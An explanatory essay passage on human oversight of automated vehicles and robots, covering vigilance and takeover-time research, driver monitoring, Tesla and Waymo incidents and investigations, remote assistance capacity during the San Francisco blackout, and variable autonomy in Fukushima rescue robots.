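Bainbridge found it ironic that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She also pointed out that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

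Her evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators' work in the 1940s. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. A driver has a more varied view than the volunteers had, but errors by a good driving system are much rarer than Mackworth's double steps.

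People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do, and drivers can give themselves another task by using a phone.

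People may also rely on the machine's behaviour instead of their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with reliable instruments. Some also had an automatic aid that occasionally failed to point out an event. When this happened, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it, although the instruments showed the event to both groups. A driver may likewise take the car's steady speed as a sign that the road ahead is clear.

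In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and other Volvo researchers had 76 people supervise a real car on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for half an hour, then failed to react to a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) drove into the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

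### Takeover times

Even a driver who recognises the danger needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, and the mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds.

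At 30 metres a second, a normal motorway speed, a driver who takes three seconds to respond travels 90 metres in that time. Full braking on a dry road adds about 50 metres, for a total of about 140. The table converts some of the average times into distances.

| Condition | Mean takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| All 520 conditions | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Level 2 | 2.14 s | 64 m |
| Level 3 or higher | 2.80 s | 84 m |
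| High urgency | 2.25 s | 68 m |
| No request to take over | 2.40 s | 72 m |
| Device in the driver's hands | 3.61 s | 108 m |

The rows overlap, and the experiments behind them differ in other ways, so studies that varied one thing at a time are better evidence of cause. In those studies, holding a device slowed drivers by an average of 1.33 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 40 metres. A visual task that left the hands free slowed them by only 0.29 seconds. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when the experiment gave them a larger time budget, so drivers with a long average time may have been able to act sooner.

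Real drivers probably take longer to respond than the averages suggest. People responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for a year is more like a participant in the first trial than in the second. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car, although simulators could bias the results in either direction, since people may respond more slowly when they know they can't get hurt.

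Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver. The standard deviation in the meta-analysis, 1.45 seconds, measures the spread between experimental conditions, not individuals. If individual times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and had the usual long tail of slow responses, about 3% of takeovers would last more than five seconds, in which time the car would travel more than 150 metres. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread, so whatever delays the typical driver probably delays the slowest ones even more.

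A driver can take over quickly but badly, for instance by swerving into another lane. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) covers the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. It found that distracting tasks made takeovers worse and that having more time to take over made them better. Longer-range sensors may therefore help more than a louder alarm, because they can give the driver more time if the car recognises the hazard.

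### Driver-monitoring cameras

If drivers can't be relied on to stay attentive, the car can monitor their attention. Older systems detect whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, which is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. Newer ones use an infrared camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and sound a warning when the driver looks away for too long.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, sets rules for what it calls driver control assistance systems. It applies in Europe and many other countries, but not in the United States. The driver remains responsible, and the car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car must give a warning. If the driver ignores it, the car must give stronger warnings and eventually stop.

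At 30 metres a second, a car travels 150 metres in those five seconds. Vasquez's last glance at her phone lasted about five seconds, so a warning under this rule would have come at about the moment she looked up. Only seven of her 23 downward glances in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more. But a five-second limit would have triggered a warning during her 26.5-second stare on the previous lap, and a system that counted repeated glances could have detected the pattern. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

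Warnings change drivers' behaviour, though not always in the intended way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, recorded 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. They triggered nearly 3,900 warnings, about half with a hand already on the wheel. As the weeks passed, the drivers responded before the warnings became serious, but they were also more often distracted or had both hands off the wheel when a warning came. They seem to have learned how much inattention they could get away with. That car monitored attention through the steering wheel. With a camera-based system, it is harder for drivers to avoid warnings without looking at the road.

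In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems and judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings measure how well a car notices and responds to inattention, not how many crashes the cameras prevent. The Volvo experiment is a reason to expect the cameras to prevent fewer crashes than their effect on where drivers look would suggest.

### Tesla under investigation

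Tesla sells the best-known supervised systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, spent almost three years investigating Autopilot and reviewed 956 reported crashes. It found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. Many drivers braked or steered very late or not at all.

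These drivers had more time to take over than the average driver needed in nearly all the experiments, but they weren't paying enough attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, given what the system let them do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

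In October 2025, the agency began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had driven through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. A car that suddenly turns across traffic creates the hazard itself, so even a driver who is watching closely may have only a second to react, and better monitoring won't add to that time.

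These investigations show that drivers can fail to use several seconds of clear warning. They cover only crashes, so they can't show how often drivers succeed.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

A professional supervisor should do better than a car owner, because the company can train them, limit their hours and forbid phones. Uber had given its operators a three-week course and banned phones, but it rarely checked whether they obeyed. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, also used two.

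When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it instead put an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. This limits the harm from a needless intervention, much as the EU does for supervisors of autonomous machinery. But stopping is a poor response to some errors, such as a turn into an oncoming lane, and the employee has no more time to react than a driver would. In January 2026, Tesla began to offer some rides without an employee in the car. A remote assistant can't replace the employee in an emergency, because the car has to handle the first few seconds without help.

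Tesla's robotaxi fleet is still too small to show whether removing the monitor was justified. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported 59 cars in three Texas cities in June 2026. If each drove 100 miles a day, which is a guess, the fleet would cover about two million miles a year. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or about four in that distance. A robotaxi fleet that was just as safe could have three crashes or six by chance.

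### Are driver and system safer together?

Drivers catch many errors. Uber's cars had driven the test route about 50,000 times before the Tempe crash. NTSB investigators found only two other collisions at any of Uber's test sites in the 18 months before the crash in which a car that had been driving itself hit something. In one, the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. The software was immature at the time, so the operators must have corrected it often.

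In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) recorded 21 Tesla owners over about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. The drivers took back control in more than 8,000 tricky situations, and the researchers concluded that they had stayed fairly vigilant. But even if the drivers handled all of these situations in time, their true failure rate could be as high as one in about 2,900, at 95% confidence. With a tricky situation about every 13 miles, that would be one failure every 37,000 miles. Not every failure leads to a crash, but the result is compatible with drivers being much less safe than usual.

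Whether the pair is safer than the driver alone depends on how many errors the driver catches. Suppose a person driving normally mishandles one dangerous situation in 10,000. Ignoring false interventions, the supervising driver has to catch at least this share of the system's errors for the pair to do as well:

| Situations the system mishandles | Errors the driver must catch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
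| 1 in 2,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None |

Better software lowers the share of errors the driver must catch, but it also gives the driver less reason to watch. If the system improves from one error in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the driver's catch rate drops from 95% to 70%, the driver and system together go from one failure in 20,000 to one in about 6,700. The driver would be safer with the system switched off, even though the system makes half as many errors.

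Carmakers' published crash rates don't show how safe today's systems are, because drivers mostly use automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and partly automated cars tend to be newer than average. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims and crashes for Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes.

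A fair test would compare drivers supervising the system with drivers driving without it, in the same kinds of car and on the same roads. A manufacturer could make the system available to willing owners on randomly chosen weeks and leave emergency braking on throughout. It would count every crash in the weeks with and without the system, including crashes shortly after the driver takes over.

Estimating how the system would do alone is harder, because it would be unethical to let it crash to find out. Engineers can instead simulate what would have happened without each takeover. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash. According to Fortune, it told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact, earlier than an attentive driver could be expected to notice Herzberg. But Uber had revised the software after studying that crash.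 A convincing simulation would use takeovers that the engineers had not seen when they wrote the software.

The randomised comparison would need about 180 million miles of driving with the system available, and the same again without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in police-reported crashes. To have the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths, it would need about 29 billion miles of each, at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Large carmakers could manage the trial for crashes within a year or so, but they would probably have to pool their data for deaths.

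## Robotaxis and their remote assistants

A robotaxi without a safety driver has to handle emergencies by itself, but in less urgent situations, if its software has low confidence in what to do next, it can call a remote assistant, who handles requests from many cars. Warehouse robots get help in much the same way, but a parcel robot waits for help in its own cell, while a robotaxi may block a traffic lane and delay an ambulance.

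Remote assistance works only if the car recognises that it needs help, somebody answers in time and the answer is right. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had trouble with all three in the year starting in December 2025.

### How remote assistance works

Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction where the traffic lights have gone out as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. If the software can't determine with confidence whether to go, the car waits and sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies. The software checks the reply against the car's sensor data, then plans how to drive across.

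The broadest account of the industry's practice is *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, based on answers from seven American companies. Nearly all said their staff only advise. The exception is Tesla, whose staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

That is teleoperation, but the speed limit makes it much less risky than it sounds. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and 6 metres at 45. But Tesla gave the senator no latency figures, so nobody outside the company can check how delayed its operators' video is.

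The other companies' figures, all one way, vary widely.

| Company | Average latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, agents overseas | 250 ms | Not stated |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

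Longer connection delays hardly matter for a car standing at a junction. Waymo's overseas connection adds a tenth of a second each way, while an agent needs at least a few seconds to look at the picture and decide. Senator Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious risk, which they would be if the car kept moving while it waited, since a car at 45 miles an hour travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds.

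The report's criticism about driving licences is stronger. Half of Waymo's agents work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local licence instead of an American one. An agent who doesn't know when American drivers must stop for a school bus can give the wrong answer even with a perfect connection.

Several companies design their cars to pull off the road and wait if they lose their connection. This is a safe fallback, but as Senator Markey's office points out, it assumes the car can get off the road without help. A car that has stopped in the middle of a junction because it doesn't know how to proceed may not be able to.

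### How many cars can one agent serve?

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can serve the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot works between calls and how long each call takes:

fan-out = (time working alone + time being helped) / time being helped

If warehouse robots each need six seconds of help every three minutes, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can support, is 30. That is an upper limit because it leaves the person no time between calls.

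In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their agents help, so we can't calculate the actual fan-out. But the number of agents limits how often the cars can get help. If a call takes 20 seconds, which is a guess, 70 agents can handle 210 requests a minute. With all 3,000 cars on the road, each could ask for help once every 14 minutes on average before the agents fell behind. With half the fleet on the road, the limit would be once every seven minutes.

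The agents can work quite close to that limit if they share one queue. Suppose requests come at random, calls vary widely in length and the agents are busy 90% of the time. If each agent served a fixed group of 43 cars, the average wait would be well over a minute, because one long call would hold up the rest of the group. If all 70 agents answered calls from the whole fleet, the average wait would be under a second, because with so many agents, one would nearly always be about to finish.

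A shared queue gives the company very little warning of a backlog. Waits stay short until the agents are almost fully occupied, and then a modest further rise in demand causes one. The calculation also assumes that cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut can leave hundreds of them needing help at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

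Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The timeline combines the two filings.

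| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are already out; Waymo sees no notable trouble at them for the next few hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests to agents rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes |
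| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a building fire; the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking another fire unit |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

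Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 pm. This figure is the easiest to misread, because the regulator's definition covers any stop of that length in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo says the total includes cars caught in congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It adds that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed an agent's help to move on.

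Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, they would have affected fewer than a quarter of the crossings. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, so somebody had to retrieve it by hand at most 64 times. However, the company did not report the length or location of each stop in the regulator's public file. These matter far more than the total, because a two-minute stop in an empty side street harms nobody, while the ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

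The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut. Emergency calls were over 40% above the daily average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars.

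Waymo's hotline for first responders was also short of staff. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning of this weakness from another city emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response. That problem was solved only after the mayor texted the company.

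The firefighters' own procedure also depends on that connection, and each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and loudspeaker. If the company can't reposition the car, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

### When too many cars ask at once

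A fleet can overwhelm its agents if its cars request help too often. Suppose, hypothetically, that all 829 cars are on the road and each one reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes, for a total of about 415 encounters a minute. At 20 seconds a call, 70 agents can handle 210 requests a minute. If the cars request help at a tenth of the signals, the agents get 41 requests a minute and there is no queue. If the cars request help at six tenths of the signals, the agents get 249 requests a minute and fall behind.

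The queue stops growing when 129 cars are standing still, 70 of them connected to an agent and 59 waiting. Stopped cars meet no more signals, so they send no new requests. The 700 cars still moving send 210 requests a minute, which is exactly what the agents can handle. The average wait is only 17 seconds.

If each call takes a minute instead, the outcome is much worse.

| Signals at which a car asks | Length of a call | Cars standing still | Average wait for an agent |
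|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 seconds | 14 | Almost none |
| 6 in 10 | 20 seconds | 129 | 17 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 1 minute | 40 | Almost none |
| 6 in 10 | 1 minute | 596 | 7.5 minutes |

In the last row the queue is still bounded, but more than two thirds of the fleet has stopped. Calls may well get longer in a real blackout, because the agent has to judge a crowded junction where some drivers ignore the usual order and a police officer may be directing traffic. The stopped cars add to the crowding, which makes the next call harder.

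The example is much busier than San Francisco was. At 415 encounters a minute, the fleet would have reached 7,000 dark signals in 17 minutes. If the actual 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly between noon and the suspension at 5:55 pm, there would have been about 20 a minute. With 70 agents working in parallel, an agent could have spent three and a half minutes on each crossing, even if the cars had requested help every time.

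So the backlog needs another explanation. Perhaps requests came in a sharp peak, calls took several minutes, or cars sent repeated requests from the same junction. The agents also served Waymo's other cities, so perhaps far fewer than 70 were free for San Francisco. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, when the requests surged, and junctions without street lighting are probably harder to judge. Waymo has not published the figures needed to identify the cause.

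Waymo's main remedy was to make the cars request help less often. Staff can now mark a region as being without power, which gives cars there good reason to expect dark signals and treat them as four-way stops without checking with an agent. This lowers the confidence threshold at which a car calls for help, but only where there is evidence to justify it. In the example, cutting requests from six in ten signals to one in ten removes the queue at either call length. Waymo would need about 200 agents on duty to achieve the same result by hiring when calls take a minute.

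The company also introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in these requests and the suspension of service. An alert that day would have helped only if someone had then quickly taken cars off the road.

When cars send fewer questions to remote agents, the agents also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment, but does not say how often an agent told a car not to go. If agents almost always confirmed the software's decision, the checks prevented little harm. Each check was also more disruptive in a blackout, because the waiting car blocked the road.

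Junctions where police direct traffic remain harder. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. During a blackout, a car that crosses junctions more decisively still has to notice when somebody is directing traffic.

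### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a prompt but wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The Waymo, which had no passengers and was coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

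The Waymo car then sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hurt.

This was a false intervention, since the car was right to stop and would have done better without the agent's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent had an outdated picture or lacked a US driving licence, but neither seems likely. The agent was in the United States, where Waymo reports an average latency of 150 milliseconds, and a picture that old would still have shown the stop arms. The agent may have misread the scene or answered too quickly.

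The question was poorly designed because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. "No" could mean either that it wasn't a school bus or that its lights were off. Two separate questions would take slightly longer to answer, but the software could compare each answer with what the cameras had detected. If the cameras had clearly identified a school bus and the agent said it wasn't one, the car could stay where it was and send the question to another agent.

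All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That is believable when the advice contradicts something the sensors detect clearly, such as a lorry crossing the car's path. It is much less believable when the advice answers the question that made the car call for help. For example, a car that can't tell whether a bus's signals are on has little basis for rejecting an agent's claim that they are off.

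An agent who wrongly says that the signals are on delays the car by perhaps half a minute, but one who wrongly says they are off may cause it to hit a child. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes any bus that might be loading children. If each agent wrongly clears the car in one case in 100, two agents making independent mistakes would both do so in only one case in 10,000. But they would see the same pictures, so their mistakes wouldn't be fully independent and the gain would be smaller. Waymo could avoid the need for a second agent by keeping the car stationary until the bus moves off.

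Software caused other violations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. According to the explanation quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Waymo had programmed this behaviour to keep its cars from holding up buses.

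The company updated the software in November 2025, but the problem continued. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate a year later, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. It is unclear how many of the later violations involved an agent. In the Austin case, at least, the car stopped correctly, then drove on because of an agent's answer.

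### Cars that entered closed lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains the company's own account, records 13 times that its cars entered construction zones in spring 2026. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

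Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a person. In June it updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three robotaxis drove into a construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block the car with their own vehicles to keep it behind them.

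The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted when its cars entered construction zones in November.

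The public record doesn't establish whether any of these cars asked for help. The recall report doesn't cover this, and a passenger's story in CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo* doesn't settle it. Elliot Slade was in a car that entered a construction lane in May and, by his account, accelerated for about 20 seconds and reached 70 miles an hour. A Waymo representative spoke to him only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. She probably worked in passenger support, since she asked whether he wanted to continue his journey, so a remote agent could have been in contact with the car without his knowing.

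Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both, so at least some of them probably did not request remote help. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane has no reason to request help, just as the household robot in the earlier example confidently picked up the disguised metal bowl. More agents, faster connections and better training would not stop that car from driving in the closed lane.

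If a car recognised the cones but gave priority to another hazard, its designers could have programmed it to ask for help. But at 70 miles an hour, a car that detects the cones from 150 metres away reaches them in less than five seconds. In that time an agent would have to notice the request, understand the picture and reply, and the car would have to act on the answer. The car also can't stop and wait, because a stationary car in a freeway lane is a serious hazard.

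An automatic rule against driving through a line of cones would therefore do more than an agent could to keep the car out of a closed area. The car could slow down, follow the remaining lane and ask for advice if it got stuck. If it did enter a closed area and detected that it had, the extra remote assistance in Waymo's recall could help it find a way out without going near the workers.

When road authorities plan a closure in advance, people can help before the car sets out. The Phoenix zones were planned closures, and Waymo has since changed its operations to identify such zones beforehand. A staff member who marks a closed ramp on the map has hours to check it, and the correction reaches every car at once. Emergency closures and misplaced cones will always be missing from the map, so the cars still need to recognise them.

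The company could also respond faster after one car makes a mistake. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. If software at the company's headquarters flagged any car that seemed to be driving behind a line of cones, an agent could check the pictures and close that stretch of road to the other cars. This wouldn't protect workers from the first car, but it might have kept some of the later ones out.

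The ban prevents these errors on California's freeways by narrowing the operating limits until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake without waiting for the car to send a request, as long as they are paying attention. On 19 November, the company also filed a new recall concerning closed freeway lanes, but it was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

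### What the rules cover

California changed its rules after the blackout and before the latest freeway incidents. Regulations that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it restrict particular parts of a fleet's operation and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the regulations set standards for remote staff, require more data from companies and let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency.

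These powers fit the three failures unevenly.

| Failure | Most relevant power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cars wait for agents and block emergency crews | Closing an area to driverless cars | A car that can't move without an answer may be unable to leave |
| An agent wrongly tells a car to pass a school bus | Standards for remote staff | California's rules don't apply in Texas, and trained people still make mistakes |
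| Cars enter freeway construction zones | Restricting freeway driving | The DMV acted only after repeated incidents |

When officials close an area, cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. On the evening of the blackout, the city messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, asking them to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire unit. The new rules add penalties, which give companies a reason to respond faster. But if a car that has to move is waiting for an agent with dozens of other requests, the company needs some way to put that car first in the queue.

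Another California law, SB 1246, doesn't become operative until July 2028. In a March 2026 report, Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls, and it has done both with Waymo's cars. Those powers suit software errors, such as the decision to drive on past a school bus, but updating the car wouldn't necessarily stop a remote agent from giving the same wrong answer again.

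A city also could not learn from a recall whether a company has enough staff for the next blackout. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and disclosure of how long cars stop and where. To judge the agents' capacity, regulators would also need to know how many requests arrive per minute at peak times, how long calls last, and how many agents are free to answer. Waymo has the records from 20 December, so it could replay that evening's requests in a simulation with its current fleet and staff and tell the city how long the last car in the queue would wait.

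## Disaster robots and Mars rovers

A robotaxi that needs advice can usually get it within seconds. A robot inside a damaged reactor building may lose its connection altogether, and a rover on Mars would wait between 6 and 45 minutes for an answer from Earth. Both robots have to manage without an operator for a while, so people must decide beforehand what they may do in that time.

Delay is usually much more harmful in a disaster than on Mars. A person trapped under rubble may not survive the wait, while a rover can stand on firm ground overnight and lose only a day's work.

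### Why people steered the robots at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the operators sent in military-grade robots to inspect the buildings. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) report in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* that plant workers with only brief training steered the robots for many hours in protective suits while the alarms on their radiation meters went off. The robots had some ability to drive themselves, but nobody trusted it enough to use it.

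Caution was reasonable because a partly collapsed building is unlike anything the software has encountered, and someone has to judge whether a victim is alive or whether a risky step is worth taking. A robot that gets stuck where people can't safely go is also hard to recover, and it may block the next one.

Like imperfect software, tired operators with a poor camera view make mistakes. The people who operated rescue robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 made mistakes while they were short of sleep and dust and bad light obscured their camera view. The workers at Fukushima probably needed to steer through debris themselves, but it is less clear that they needed to steer along every unobstructed corridor.

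### When the link fails

Thick concrete and rubble limit radio communication, and a cable can get tangled, as Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) point out in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*. Quince, a tracked Japanese rescue robot, trailed a cable through the reactor 2 building at Fukushima in October 2011. The cable failed while Quince was still inside, and the workers had to leave the robot there.

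When a robot that depends entirely on teleoperation loses its link, all it can do is stop. That is safe for a parcel robot, but a robot stranded in a reactor building will run down its battery and may never move again.

A better rule is for the robot to retrace its path until it regains the signal. This needs little autonomy, because the robot has already crossed that ground and can follow its own record of the route. At 0.4 metres a second, a robot that has gone 30 metres past its last contact would be back in range after 75 seconds. The rule fails if the ground has shifted or the robot came down a drop it can't climb. Operators may also prefer the robot to finish searching and bring its pictures back, which risks the robot but saves the time of a second trip, and they have to make that choice before they send it in.

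### Control that passes back and forth

In variable autonomy, control passes between the operator and the robot during the task. The 2016 study tested the simplest version, in which the operator could press a button to switch between steering with a joystick and clicking a point on a map for the robot to drive to by itself.

Twenty-three people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its navigation worse. In another, they distracted the operator by asking whether the two solid shapes on each of ten cards were the same. People who could switch between steering the robot themselves and letting it drive did better overall than people confined to either mode, because they could steer through the noise and let the robot drive while they looked at the cards.

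An operator who is overwhelmed or out of contact can't press the button, though. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin therefore built a controller that can also start the switch. It works as follows:

1. A route planner that assumes an ideal world without noise or unexpected obstacles calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal.
2. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed towards the goal. The difference is the error, which has a maximum of 0.1 metres a second.
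3. It smooths the error, so that new error = 0.06 × latest reading + 0.94 × previous smoothed error.
4. If the smoothed error passes about 0.07, control switches to whichever of the two was not driving. If the robot is reversing, nothing changes, since the driver is probably trying to get out of a corner.

One bad reading adds at most 0.006 to the smoothed error, so a brief hesitation does not trigger a switch. A robot that stands still produces the maximum error at every reading, which triggers a switch after about 20 readings. The researchers replayed the runs from 2016 and chose the smoothing and threshold that best predicted when people had pressed the button.

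For the first test, 16 of the earlier participants returned to the same simulated maze seven months later. Each did one run in which both the operator and the controller could switch, and one in which only the controller could. The researchers compared these runs with the same people's 2016 runs, in which only the operator could switch.

| Average per run | Operator switches | Either switches | Controller switches |
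|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for a set of cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches of control | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

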